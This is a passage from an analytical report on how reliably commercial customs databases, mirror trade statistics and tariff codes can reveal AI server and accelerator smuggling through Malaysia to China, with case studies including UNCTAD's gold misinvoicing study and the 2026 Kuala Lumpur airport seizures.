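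These mistakes can carry over into other people's research. In *Scrutinizing Shipment Records To Thwart Illegal Timber Trade*, Datta, Muthiah and colleagues (2022) used commodity codes to select wood products from Panjiva's US import records for 2015 to 2017, and then trained a model to find unusual shipments, with the code as one of its inputs. A wrong code could therefore affect which shipments they examined and which looked suspicious. Flaaen and colleagues suggest that researchers write their own method for assigning codes, which they could publish for others to repeat.

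Dollar values are less reliable than codes because manifests do not require them. A small share of shippers include a value in the description. For other shipments, Panjiva leaves the value blank or estimates it by multiplying the weight by an average price from public trade statistics.

This method can badly underestimate the value of AI servers, which share their codes with ordinary computers. Suppose a shipment contains forty servers, each weighing 130 kilograms and containing eight accelerators. At $33,800 per accelerator, the average implied by Bloomberg's totals for Megaspeed, the shipment is worth about $10.8 million. If the average price for computers is $150 a kilogram, the estimate will be $780,000.

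Weight errors make this worse. Panjiva corrects misplaced decimal points and wrong units, which usually improves the data. But if its software flagged 5,200 kilograms as too heavy for forty computers and changed it to 520, the estimated value would fall to $78,000.

PIERS makes its own value estimates, so one shipment can have different values in two databases owned by the same company. A dollar total from American sea records is therefore mostly a vendor's estimate rather than a sum of declared values. According to Tortoriello and colleagues, most countries' records include declared values, except those of the United States and Brazil.

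### Changes to old records

Panjiva sends its data customers complete copies of its database, along with smaller files that add, change or delete records. About three-quarters of a month's final container volume is in the database by the end of the month, and nearly all of it is there within another two weeks.

Vendors can change company identities much later. Flaaen and colleagues measured how much of the fall in US imports early in the pandemic came from existing trading partners shipping less, and how much from companies that stopped importing or changed suppliers. The share from companies that stopped or switched was larger in an earlier version of their paper. It shrank after Panjiva updated its identity numbers for shippers and recipients, although the cargo was the same. Flaaen and colleagues advise caution with recent findings that depend on these numbers.

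A finding about chips could change in the same way. A reporter might search Panjiva in March and correctly find 100 servers under Alder Compute's identity number. If Panjiva decided in June that the 40 listed under "Alder Cmpute" belonged to someone else, a reader who repeated the search would find 60. Without a copy of the March data, the reader could not tell whether the reporter had miscounted or Panjiva had reassigned the records.

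### Names that importers can withhold

Some companies are missing because the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* lets importers have names withheld for two years at a time. An importer doesn't have to show that publication would hurt its business, according to eCFR, and a single request can cover all of its suppliers.

Customs then removes the names and addresses of the shipper, the recipient and the party to notify on arrival. The ship, port, weight, description and container number remain. Forty servers bought by such a company would still count towards national imports, but an analyst could not assign them to a buyer. PIERS fills the empty name fields with the word "Order", so a ranking of importers might mistakenly count all these companies as one.

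A request to withhold an importer's name applies only to the exact name the importer gives. Walmart's name is usually withheld, but some shipments remain visible because someone misspelled it. In 2018 its visible imports rose sharply when "Walmart Inc. Bentonville" began to appear on bills of lading, then fell to almost nothing by mid-2019, probably because Walmart asked customs to withhold that version too. An analyst unaware of this could mistake the 2018 rise for a surge in trade.

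Flaaen and colleagues also suspect that companies are more likely to hide new suppliers than established ones that competitors already know about. If so, a new buyer of AI servers would be harder to find than an established one.

The regulation gives accredited reporters a little more access than other people. They may examine ships' manifests and copy withheld names, but they may not publish those names, and a customs officer must review their notes. A reporter could in principle use a manifest to check whether a vendor had identified a company correctly, but could not publish the withheld name as evidence.

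### Cargo that arrives by air or land

Air cargo is a larger gap for anyone tracking accelerators. In 2015 ImportGenius asked customs for the public parts of all air manifests from January to July 2014, and customs refused. Panjiva asked for five days of manifests in January 2017, and the two companies sued together later that year.

Their case centred on a badly drafted 1996 correction to the disclosure law. The correction called for replacing the words "such manifest", but Congress had already inserted "vessel or aircraft" between them. Editors could not carry out the instruction as written, and the U.S. Code still refers to a "vessel vessel or aircraft manifest". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit resolved the ambiguity using a Senate committee report, which explained that the correction was meant to limit disclosure to vessel manifests. The law defines vessels as watercraft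 and expressly excludes aircraft.

A federal district court in Minnesota had read the law the other way in 2018, so another court might still disagree with the Second Circuit. Even if one did, vendors would still face customs regulations that generally exempt from disclosure the electronic information carriers submit in advance for air, truck and rail cargo, according to *Maintaining vessel manifest confidentiality*, a guide from the logistics company C.H. Robinson.

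Ships carried nearly half of US imports by value in 2019. Aircraft carried 29 percent of imports from China and 40 percent of those from Germany, while 89 percent of imports from Mexico came by land or other means. Flaaen and colleagues chose furniture for one of their main examples partly because it seldom travels by air, and avoided semiconductors because they often do.

AI servers are so expensive that air freight adds little to their cost. Flying a 130-kilogram server worth $270,000 would add only half a percent to its price, even at $10 a kilogram, and the buyer could start using it weeks earlier. A company's absence from American sea records is therefore almost no evidence that it has not imported accelerators.

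American records are even less useful for tracking accelerators that leave the country, because they omit exports by air and the names of foreign recipients. An investigator tracing Nvidia hardware sent from California to Malaysia would need Malaysian import records or the seller's own documents.

Other countries' data can fill some of the gaps. Panjiva's Mexican and Indian records cover all means of transport, so a truckload of servers going from Mexico to Texas could appear among Mexico's exports even though it would be missing from the American data.

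### What vendors could publish about their cleaning

Despite these problems, most people would find the raw data nearly unusable. PIERS alone handles close to 60,000 bills of lading a day, according to S&P Global's *Bill of Lading (PIERS)*, and much of their content is free text. Flaaen and colleagues still had to do a good deal of cleaning on data that Panjiva had already processed. To track ships, they used about six million records, more than 2.5 million of which lacked the ship's official identification number. More than 2,000 of the 15,000 identification numbers that did appear were attached to several ship names. They standardised the names, used matching software, checked 2,000 possible matches by hand and looked up some of the remaining ships individually. This allowed them to identify the ship in more than 5.6 million records.

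Few newsrooms could do the same for company names, because there are far more of them. Reporters who tried would also make mistakes, but they could show readers every decision they had made, which a vendor's customers usually cannot do.

To make its work checkable, a vendor would need to let someone trace each record it sells back to what the carrier filed, but it would not need to publish its software. Vendors already provide some of the information needed to trace records.

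| Step | What a checker would need | What vendors already provide |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and amendments | The rules, and a list of records removed or replaced | PIERS explains how it combines master and house bills |
| Company names | Every spelling assigned to a company, with the reason | Panjiva includes the original names alongside its own versions |
| Commodity codes | The source of each code, and the error rate on a sample coded by hand | Panjiva marks codes chosen by its algorithm |
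| Dollar values | Whether each value is an estimate, and the price used to make it | PIERS says that all its values are estimates |
| Revisions | Dated copies of earlier versions, or a full log of changes | Panjiva sends data customers files of changes |

Error rates are the most important omission. S&P Global's *Understanding Current Risks and Opportunities in Cross Border Trade* (2025) recommends a "reliable AI model" for translating goods descriptions into commodity codes, but does not give the model's error rate. Even a published overall error rate might not help much with AI servers, which make up such a small part of trade that a model could be right 95 percent of the time across all goods and still misclassify most servers. A useful test would report results for servers separately.

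Kirchner's *Research Desk*, a service for academic researchers, does less cleaning. It leaves company names as the carriers filed them and tells users to select every spelling that belongs to the firm they are studying. Users can copy the database query and cite the exact web address of their search. Readers can then see which names the user chose, but the result still depends on the user's skill. A saved query may also return a different answer later if the underlying records change.

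Vendors have reason to keep their lists of matched names private, because the lists are a large part of what they sell. They could still release the matches behind a particular finding. For the invented Alder Compute, a vendor would release two spellings of the name and the bill numbers of the shipments under each, which would be of little use to a competitor. A sceptic could then buy the customs files for the relevant days and check whether they contain the shipments and whether the vendor left any out.

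The same disclosure would help less with Megaspeed. If Malaysia's customs data are closed to the public, as Trade Data Pro says, a sceptic cannot buy an official file to check the records against. Big Trade Data could publish every spelling it matched to Megaspeed, and outsiders could judge whether the matches were sensible, but they would still be relying on the vendor's copies of the declarations.

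## The gap between Chinese and Malaysian server statistics

A finding based on national trade statistics does not depend on a vendor's private copies of customs records. When goods move from one country to another, both governments usually publish a figure for the trade, and a researcher can compare these paired figures, which statisticians call mirror statistics.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz compared these figures for Epoch AI in November 2026, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, and called the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China via Malaysia.

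The mirror gap is the importing country's figure minus the exporting country's, in this case $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion. A positive gap means that the importing country recorded more goods arriving than the exporting country recorded leaving. At $25,000 each, the lower of the two H100 prices used earlier to check Megaspeed's purchases, $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 H100s. That is about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China through 2025. Both numbers cover hardware that physically enters China and exclude computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad.

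Two countries' records of the same trade (mirror statistics) rarely agree, even when every trader is honest. Whether smuggling best explains the $3.2 billion gap depends on how much of it ordinary causes could produce.

### Freight, markups and timing

Exporting countries generally value goods at their own border. Importing countries usually add freight and insurance, so the same shipment has a higher value in the importer's statistics. If these costs added 10 percent, China's $3.8 billion would correspond to about $3.45 billion at the Malaysian border ($3.8 billion ÷ 1.1). Subtracting Malaysia's $0.6 billion leaves a gap of about $2.9 billion.

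Ten percent is a common rule of thumb for goods in general, but it is far too high for AI servers. Flying a $270,000 server costs about half a percent of its price, and at that rate the adjustment removes only $19 million. Freight is a larger share of an ordinary server's price, but it would have to cost more than five times as much as the goods to close the gap.

Middlemen's markups could explain more of the gap. Suppose a trader in Hong Kong buys servers from a Malaysian exporter for $10 million, resells them to a company in Shanghai for $15 million, and has them shipped straight from Malaysia to Shanghai. Malaysia records $10 million and China records $15 million, although nobody has hidden anything. If every shipment carried a 50 percent markup, the gap would fall to about $1.9 billion. Markups that high would be strange for ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can buy from many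 suppliers, but easier to understand for restricted ones.

Transit time explains very little of the gap over two years. Goods that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in China in January 2024 count in China's total but not in Malaysia's, while goods in transit at the end of 2025 count only in Malaysia's. China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month. Even if a full month's trade was in transit at the start of the period and none at the end, the effect would be about 5 percent of the gap.

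### Country of origin and country of destination

The two countries also follow different rules for recording each other as trading partners. China's customs statistics assign imports to their country of origin, where the goods were made or last substantially changed. China even appears as a source of its own imports, because some Chinese goods go to Hong Kong and come back. Exporters, by contrast, normally declare the last destination they know of. A Malaysian company that sells servers to a Hong Kong distributor may not know that the distributor will send them to Shenzhen.

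How a shipment affects the gap depends on where the servers came from and what each trader declared. The table follows $10 million of servers along six routes, ignoring freight and markups.

| What happens to the servers | Malaysia's server exports to China | China's server imports from Malaysia | Mirror gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in Malaysia and shipped openly to China | $10 million | $10 million | None |
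| Built in Malaysia, sold to Hong Kong and resold to China | None (counted under Hong Kong) | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Built in Taiwan and openly re-exported from Malaysia to China | $10 million | None (counted under Taiwan) | −$10 million |
| Built in Malaysia, exported under a false description, declared correctly in China | None | $10 million | +$10 million |
| Built in Taiwan, exported from Malaysia under a false description, declared correctly in China | None | None (counted under Taiwan) | None |
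| Built in Taiwan, exported from Malaysia under a false description, declared in China as Malaysian | None | $10 million | +$10 million |

Resale through Hong Kong could in principle account for the entire $3.2 billion without any false declaration. If it did, Malaysia's tables should show about $3 billion of server exports to Hong Kong. If they showed only $500 million, Hong Kong could account for at most that much plus any markup. Hong Kong also publishes the origin and destination of the goods it re-exports, so a researcher could check how many Malaysian computers went on to the mainland. Singapore and other trading hubs need the same check.

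A large flow through Hong Kong would not prove that the trade was lawful. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia processors going through Malaysia to Hong Kong as well as to the mainland. Older evidence also suggests that traders use Hong Kong partly for concealment. *Offshoring Tariff Evasion* (Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei, 2005) found that the share of goods reaching mainland China through Hong Kong was larger where Chinese tariffs were higher, although the detour brought no legal tax advantage.

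The smuggling explanation is harder to apply to servers built in Taiwan. If a smuggler moves one from Malaysia to China and the Chinese importer declares its origin correctly, China counts it as an import from Taiwan and the mirror gap does not change. The gap may therefore miss a lot of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, up from about $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. The March 2025 figure is about half the value of the server imports that China recorded from Malaysia in two years. Much of the equipment presumably stayed in Malaysian data centres, but the mirror gap is a poor guide to how much was sent on.

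Smuggled servers could therefore produce the gap only if they were built in Malaysia or if importers wrongly declared them Malaysian. Both are plausible. Malaysia has server factories, and assembling accelerators and other parts into a working server is often enough to give it Malaysian origin. A customs broker holding a Malaysian invoice might also enter Malaysia as the origin without asking where the server was built. Importers of American-built servers had a financial reason to misstate the origin deliberately, because China's extra tariffs on American goods briefly reached 125 percent in the spring of 2025.

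Openly re-exported Taiwanese servers can instead make a gap look smaller than it is. If they made up half of Malaysia's recorded exports, only $0.3 billion of those exports would have a counterpart in China's Malaysian figure, and the gap between comparable goods would be $3.5 billion. Malaysia publishes re-exports separately from exports of its own products, so a researcher can check whether the $0.6 billion includes one or both.

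### Free zones, withheld figures and different codes

Statistical agencies normally exclude goods that only pass through a country on their way somewhere else. A pallet of Taiwanese servers moved between planes in Kuala Lumpur should count as neither a Malaysian import nor a Malaysian export. China should count it as an import from Taiwan, so transit widens the gap only when the importer reports the wrong origin.

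Free zones are areas where companies can store or process goods without paying import duty, and some countries leave part of the zones' trade out of their statistics. Many of Malaysia's electronics factories are in such zones. If Malaysia's figures missed servers shipped from these zones, the omission could account for billions of dollars of the gap. It would probably also affect other electronics from the same zones, so a researcher could compare the two countries' figures for disk drives or laptops. If China also recorded six times as many laptops from Malaysia as Malaysia recorded sending, a fault in the statistics would be a more likely explanation for the gap than server smuggling.

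Agencies also withhold some figures to protect companies. When one firm makes nearly all of a country's exports of a product, publishing the total would reveal its sales, so the agency may leave the figure out or move it to a broader category. Someone who reads the blank as zero will mistakenly find a gap between the two countries' figures. This is a real possibility for servers, because a few large factories can dominate a country's exports.

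Using different product codes for the same goods could produce a gap of any size. A Malaysian exporter might classify a chassis full of circuit boards as computer parts, under heading 8473, while the Chinese importer classifies it as a computer, under 8471. Comparing the combined totals for both headings would reveal this. If the gap is $3.2 billion for computers but only $0.3 billion for computers and parts together, most of the missing exports were probably recorded as parts. Adding integrated circuits would make the comparison less useful, because Malaysia's trade in those with China is so large that ordinary discrepancies could hide $3 billion.

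A wrong code can also be deliberate. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) describes servers falsely declared as "computer components" before their planned re-export to another part of Asia. If such a shipment reached China and the importer declared it as servers, it would create the same mismatch as an honest disagreement about codes.

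Freight and timing therefore explain little of the gap. Resale through other countries, free-zone omissions, withheld figures and different codes could each explain most of the remaining $2.9 billion, but researchers can test all four against published tables. Each test that fails to find the missing exports strengthens the case for smuggling.

### Why smuggled servers would appear in Chinese statistics

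Accelerators that reach China in breach of American export controls can still appear in China's official import figures. Those controls are not Chinese law, so a Chinese company generally commits no offence at home by importing the chips.

The importer also has practical reasons to declare a server as a server. China charges no ordinary tariff on computers. It charges value-added tax, but a business with the customs paperwork can usually deduct what it paid at the border from the tax it owes on its own sales. The same paperwork helps it pay a foreign supplier through a bank and enter the machines in its accounts. A false description would put these benefits at risk and save very little money.

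Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia, under pressure from Washington, began requiring permits in 2025 to ship AI chips of American origin. An exporter who truthfully declared China as the destination would invite questions from Malaysian officials, and the declaration might reach American ones. The exporter may therefore lie about a shipment that the importer describes truthfully.

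This difference in incentives is the best argument for Juniewicz's reading, because it predicts a gap in the direction the statistics show. It also predicts that the gap should grow after Malaysia's 2025 permit rule, which gave exporters who already had to worry about American law a local reason to hide shipments. If monthly figures showed the gap widening then while China's imports stayed level, an error in free-zone statistics would be a less convincing explanation. A gap that was just as wide in 2021, before the United States restricted these chips, would be hard to reconcile with smuggling.

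Some Chinese importers have reasons to be vague in customs declarations. Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia hardware, and a reseller may not want its supplier's name in a customs file. Servers that arrive labelled as something else, or in a courier's luggage, don't appear in either country's server total. The value of servers smuggled through Malaysia could therefore be higher than $3.2 billion, or lower given the innocent explanations for the gap.

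### Tax evasion between Hong Kong and China

Economists have used mirror statistics to study illegal trade for decades. One of the most successful studies, Fisman and Wei's *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, product by product. Chinese importers had a reason to understate their imports because they paid tariffs and value-added tax on them. Fisman and Wei therefore subtracted reported imports from reported exports and called the difference the evasion gap.

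They found that a one-percentage-point increase in the tax rate was associated with a 3 percent increase in evasion. Suppose Hong Kong records $100 million of exports to China of each of two products, and China taxes one at 20 percent and the other at 30 percent. If China records $90 million of imports of the first product, the estimate implies that it will record about $67 million of the second. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, evasion rose dramatically once tax rates passed the median of 34 percent.

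The result is persuasive because it does not depend on the size of any one gap. Freight, timing and careless record-keeping also create gaps, but there is no obvious reason those gaps would be larger for heavily taxed products. Fisman and Wei did not need to measure these other causes as long as the causes were unrelated to tax.

Fisman and Wei also found that a product's evasion gap was smaller when China taxed closely related products more heavily, which is what relabelling would produce. If frozen chicken were taxed at 40 percent and frozen turkey at 20 percent, some importers would declare chicken as turkey. China would then record more turkey imports than actually arrived, and the turkey gap would shrink.

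Researchers could apply the same test to servers. If Malaysian exporters disguise servers as components, Malaysia should record more component exports to China than China records as imports, and fewer server exports than China records as imports. Suppose Malaysia recorded $5 billion of component exports to China and China recorded $4 billion of component imports from Malaysia. The $1 billion difference could be servers declared as components. But smugglers can also lie about value, which weakens the test. A $270,000 server declared as a $5,000 component would add $270,000 to the server gap but only $5,000 to the component gap.

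Comparing countries would also help. If smuggling causes the gaps in server statistics, they should be large for places investigators already suspect as smuggling routes and small for places with no known diversion. Fisman and Wei could compare many products with different tax rates, but servers have only a few codes and a few routes to compare, so even a clear pattern would be weaker evidence than theirs.

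### South African gold

UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, drew a much bolder conclusion from mirror gaps in 2016. It studied commodities from Chile, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria, South Africa and Zambia for misinvoicing, in which traders deliberately misstate the price, quantity or type of goods on customs papers. When it announced the study, UNCTAD (2016) said that some developing countries were losing as much as 67 percent of their exports to misinvoicing.

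That percentage matches the study's figure for South African gold. According to Minerals Council South Africa, which represents the country's mining companies, the study put the under-invoicing of gold exports at $78.2 billion between 2000 and 2014, or 67 percent of the total. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, quotes the study's claim that "virtually all gold exported by South Africa leaves the country unreported". If that were true, mining companies would have been smuggling on an enormous scale for fifteen years without the authorities noticing.

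The Chamber of Mines, later renamed the Minerals Council, hired the consultancy Eunomix to review the study. Eunomix's first report, *A review of the UNCTAD study on trade misinvoicing*, describes itself as independent but not peer reviewed. In its final report, Eunomix wrote that the Chamber had set the broad objectives and supplied public data but had not influenced the method or results. The Chamber's members had an interest in the outcome, so the explanation deserves more weight than Eunomix's assurances.

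Differences in classification accounted for most of the missing gold. The Center for Global Development explains that South Africa had recorded its gold exports as "money", while its trading partners classified them differently. Merchandise statistics include gold sold as a commodity but leave out monetary gold, the kind that central banks hold as reserves. The same bars could therefore be missing from South Africa's merchandise exports but appear in another country's imports. UNCTAD had used only Comtrade, the United Nations' database of national trade statistics, but the gold appeared in data from South Africa's central bank, its statistical agency and the Chamber itself.

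With those sources, Eunomix reduced the unexplained amount to $19.5 billion, a quarter of the original figure. BusinessLIVE's *Study pokes holes in flawed Unctad gold exports report* (2016) gives the remainder as 19 billion rand, worth less than a tenth as much. The newspaper probably printed the wrong currency, since the Minerals Council's own account uses dollars. According to the article, some of the remainder could be foreign gold that South Africa's Rand Refinery had processed and exported, or could come from assumptions about the gold price.

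UNCTAD replied that the discrepancies meant, at best, that the data were not transparent enough and, at worst, that the country was losing tax revenue and foreign exchange. It also pointed out that South Africa had changed its figures in September 2016, after the study first appeared. The revision raised recorded gold exports for 2000 to 2014 from about $34 billion to about $62 billion. The $28 billion increase is more than a third of the $78.2 billion that UNCTAD had attributed to misinvoicing.

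UNCTAD issued a revised version in December 2016 but kept its method. In August 2017 the Chamber asked it to withdraw the study, in a statement Politicsweb published as *UNCTAD should withdraw fatally flawed report* (2017). UNCTAD had good reason to complain about the statistics, and even the industry's consultants could not account for all the gold at first. But its evidence supported only that complaint, not the much more serious charge that nearly all of a country's gold was smuggled.

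The server gap could have a similar cause. Malaysia's figure would be too low if its exporters or its statistical agency regularly put AI servers in a category that the comparison excluded. Juniewicz allows for this by writing "consistent with", while UNCTAD treated the gap in its announcement as a measurement of misinvoicing. Headlines about $3 billion of smuggled chips can easily leave out this distinction.

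### What a second analyst could check

Repeating the subtraction takes little time or money. To do so, a sceptic in Malaysia's trade ministry would need the product codes, the months, the direction of trade, the treatment of re-exports and the exchange rates. No licence prevents anyone from publishing the tables alongside the result. An analyst who disagreed with the product codes could change them and show how the gap moved, which readers of Bloomberg's Megaspeed total cannot do.

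The download date matters too, because governments revise their statistics. Repeating UNCTAD's calculation with the South African data available in October 2016 would have given a different answer from the one published in July. South Africa also merged its figures for monetary and non-monetary gold for 2011 to 2014, so nobody could use the new data to repeat the estimate for those years. Keeping a dated copy of the tables allows others to repeat the original calculation.

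Quantities can also help show what the servers were. China's $3.8 billion could represent about 14,000 AI servers at $270,000 each, or 760,000 ordinary servers at $5,000 each. If the tables also give the number of units, dividing the value by that number gives an average price. An average near $270,000 would be strong evidence that most of the machines contained expensive accelerators. A lower average is harder to interpret, because a mix of 10,000 AI servers and 220,000 ordinary ones would also total $3.8 billion but average only about $16,500 each.

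Even a high price would not show that the imports broke American rules. Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, for the Chinese market and could sell it there without a licence until April 2025. Servers containing H20s could therefore have reached China legally during more than half of the period. That would not explain the missing exports, but a distributor in Hong Kong might.

National totals include no names, so nobody can use them to link the $3.2 billion gap to particular shipments, even the ones C4ADS found in trade records. Those shipments were worth less than half a percent of the gap, and some of them did not go through Malaysia.

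Intent is even harder to establish from these figures, which look the same whether an exporter lied about the destination, sold to a customer who lied, or sold to a Hong Kong dealer who later found a buyer in Shenzhen. Malaysian and Chinese customs could tell these cases apart by matching their declarations for individual shipments, but outsiders can see only the totals.

Even a server whose route is known may not be part of the gap. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) describes one that the manufacturer had shipped to Malaysia. If Gigabyte built it in Taiwan, a truthful import declaration would have placed it among China's imports from Taiwan rather than from Malaysia.

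## AI servers declared as computer components

On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport inspected a shipment declared as "computer components" and found 72 servers containing advanced AI chips. Customs valued them at 52.9 million ringgit, about $13 million. On 15 October, officers at the same airport found another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, declared as "electric components". These cases are useful because outsiders know both what the trader declared and what the shipments contained.

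Both shipments were in the airport's free trade zone, on their way to another Asian country without the permit that Malaysian law requires. Fortune reports that the October servers came from an Asian country, but officials would not name it or the destination. They linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. The June servers were worth about $180,000 each and the October servers about $407,000 each, so the October servers probably held newer or more accelerators.

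### What a database search would have found

News reports of the seizures do not give the commodity codes or declared values. Whether a database search would have found the shipments depends on how much of the declaration the trader falsified.

| Search | Finds the servers if | Misses them if |
|---|---|---|
| Code for complete servers (8471.50) | The trader gave the right code and lied only in the description | The code matched the false description |
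| Code for computer parts (8473.30) | The trader filed "computer components" there | The trader used a code for electrical goods, as "electric components" might suggest |
| "Nvidia", "H100" or "server" | A model or part number appeared elsewhere in the description | The description contained only the false words |
| "Computer components" | The June wording appears in the record | The wording differs, as it did in October |
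| Declared value above $1 million | The trader declared the true value | The trader declared the price of cheap parts |

The June shipment would have stood out if the trader had declared its true value. Taiwan exported only $60.8 million of computer parts to Malaysia in all of March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the shipment was worth about a fifth of that. But if the trader had declared $5,000 a server, the total would have been $360,000, which is unremarkable for a pallet of electronics. The weight might then have helped reveal the false value. At 130 kilograms each, 72 servers weigh more than nine tonnes, so $360,000 works out at about $38 a kilogram, which is suspiciously low for computer equipment.

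All of these searches would have failed if the database held no record of the shipment. The trader had listed Malaysia as a transit point, so there may never have been a Malaysian import declaration for a vendor to collect. Searching by company name would not depend on how the goods were described, but officials have not named the Malaysian firms that handled the shipments.

False descriptions can also make a count too high. Five days after the June seizure, officers at the airport found 4,760 cartridges of drug-laced vape liquid hidden in computer casings, The Straits Times reports. If the exporter had declared the boxes as computers, an analyst would have counted them as hardware.

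### Codes for chips, boards and servers

The correct customs code for an accelerator can change several times before it reaches a data centre. A bare chip is classified as an integrated circuit, under heading 8542. Once a factory mounts the chip on a board, the board is usually classified as a computer part, under 8473.30, or a separate computer unit, under 8471.80. A complete server goes under 8471.50.

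The United States has a ten-digit code specifically for graphics processing units, 8542.31.0040, but searching only that code would miss much of the trade in them. De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that US imports under this code were far below what Nvidia's production in Taiwan would suggest. They think manufacturers often build the chips into graphics cards or servers before exporting them.

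Complete servers are the easiest to classify. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), a ruling for the manufacturer Pegatron, U.S. Customs and Border Protection agreed that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack belongs under 8471.50. It put the rack's 18 compute trays, which hold four GPUs each, under the same code, so 72 GPUs could be recorded as one unit or 18. It also decided that racks assembled in Mexico from Taiwanese trays are still Taiwanese for U.S. trade duties.

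Boards are harder to classify. In late 2021 Atlas Power, a cryptocurrency company, imported Nvidia boards that each carried a graphics chip and memory but no CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs a computer. It declared them as computer parts under 8473.30, and customs accepted the code. When Atlas later sued over a 25 percent duty, the government's lawyers argued that the boards belonged under 8543.90, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines.

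Judge Wang (2026), in *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, asked whether the boards were parts or accessories, whether the machines they went into were computers, and whether that was their main use. The boards worked only when plugged into a machine with a CPU, which settled the first and last questions. On whether the machines were computers, the government argued that Atlas's servers could only mine cryptocurrency and so were not freely programmable, but its own expert had testified that the owner could install a different operating system. Wang classified the boards under 8473.30, although Atlas still had to pay the duty. The decision came more than four years after the imports, and until then the government had defended two different codes for the same board.

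A board's tariff classification can depend on whether it carries a CPU. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) placed a board with an AMD chip that combines a CPU and a GPU under 8471.50, which covers processing units. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), the agency instead used 8473.30, which covers parts. By that logic, an Nvidia board carrying both CPUs and accelerators would probably be classified as a processing unit rather than a part.

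This uncertainty predates Nvidia's AI business. In January 1996, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1996) classified a graphics accelerator board under 8473.30, but in August the agency used 8471.80 in *The tariff classification of a graphics accelerator, software, and interface cards* (1996). The products may have differed in ways that justified different codes, but an exporter looking for guidance on "graphics accelerators" would have found support for either one.

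No six-digit code isolates AI hardware because the codes describe the kind of machine, not its performance. American officials faced this problem when they introduced a 25 percent duty on certain AI chips in January 2026. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) tells importers to start with codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, then check each product's processing performance and memory bandwidth against two sets of limits. Nvidia's H200 falls within one set. The H100 does not, because it has the same processing performance but lower memory bandwidth, although importers can declare both chips under the same code.

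Importers must now use an additional tariff number to show whether goods under the three codes meet those limits. American customs can therefore identify some AI chips in its own records. The manifests that vendors buy do not include this number, and other countries are not required to collect it.

### The 2028 revision of the Harmonized System

The next edition of the Harmonized System, which takes effect on 1 January 2028, will probably not solve the problem. The World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* describes 428 new six-digit codes, with particular attention to vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, but mentions no new code for AI servers or accelerators. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)235* (2025) lists semiconductors among the products with updated rules, but not servers.

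The review ran from July 2019 to June 2025, so much of the work came before trade in AI servers grew rapidly. Electric toothbrushes will get their own code, 8509.50, because trade in them has grown. AI servers can't get their own code before 2033 if the organisation returns to its usual five-year schedule.

The World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022* match old codes to new ones, so anyone can use them to check for smaller changes. The prefix "ex" means that only some of the goods under an old code have moved to the new one. If "ex 8471.50" appeared beside a new code, an analyst would have to adjust for the change before comparing server imports in 2027 and 2028. The tables are a guide and have no legal force.

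### Ambiguity, mistakes and lies

Trade between Taiwan and the United States shows how widely customs records can honestly disagree over codes. Both governments publish figures by six-digit code, and exporters have little reason to hide AI hardware going to American buyers. The table sums the monthly figures for January to July 2025 from the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

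| Code | US imports from Taiwan ($ billion) | Taiwan's exports to the US ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units, including servers) | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 (other computer units) | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 (computer parts) | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The totals differ by less than 4 percent, but Taiwan recorded almost four times as much under 8471.80 as the United States did. Taiwanese exporters probably declare many accelerator boards as computer units, while American importers declare them as parts. In July alone, the United States recorded $5.1 billion more under 8471.50 than Taiwan did, which is more than the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian server figures for two years.

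A mistake is different because the trader has no reasonable argument for the code. Suppose a broker who usually handles boards files a shipment of complete servers under 8473.30 out of habit. The broker might still describe the goods as "8-GPU server, 10 units", matching the invoice. An analyst searching for "server" would then find the shipment, and the mismatch between code and description would help them spot the error.

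Exposing a deliberately false declaration usually requires evidence from outside the customs record. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using papers that misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Prosecutors charged two other men and allege that workers in one part of the scheme replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

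Even then, the code might have been correct, because Nvidia classifies its accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30. A smuggler could describe an H100 board as a "computer part" and use the right code while still hiding what it is. The evidence of wrongdoing came from the false recipients, the missing export licences and more than $50 million in payments from China. An analyst who found the same declaration in a database would have no good reason to call it false.

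The Kuala Lumpur shipments are easier to judge because officers found complete servers, and no reasonable reading of the rules makes a complete server a component. But the false description doesn't show who lied, because the company that arranged the transport might have copied it from its customer's invoice in good faith.

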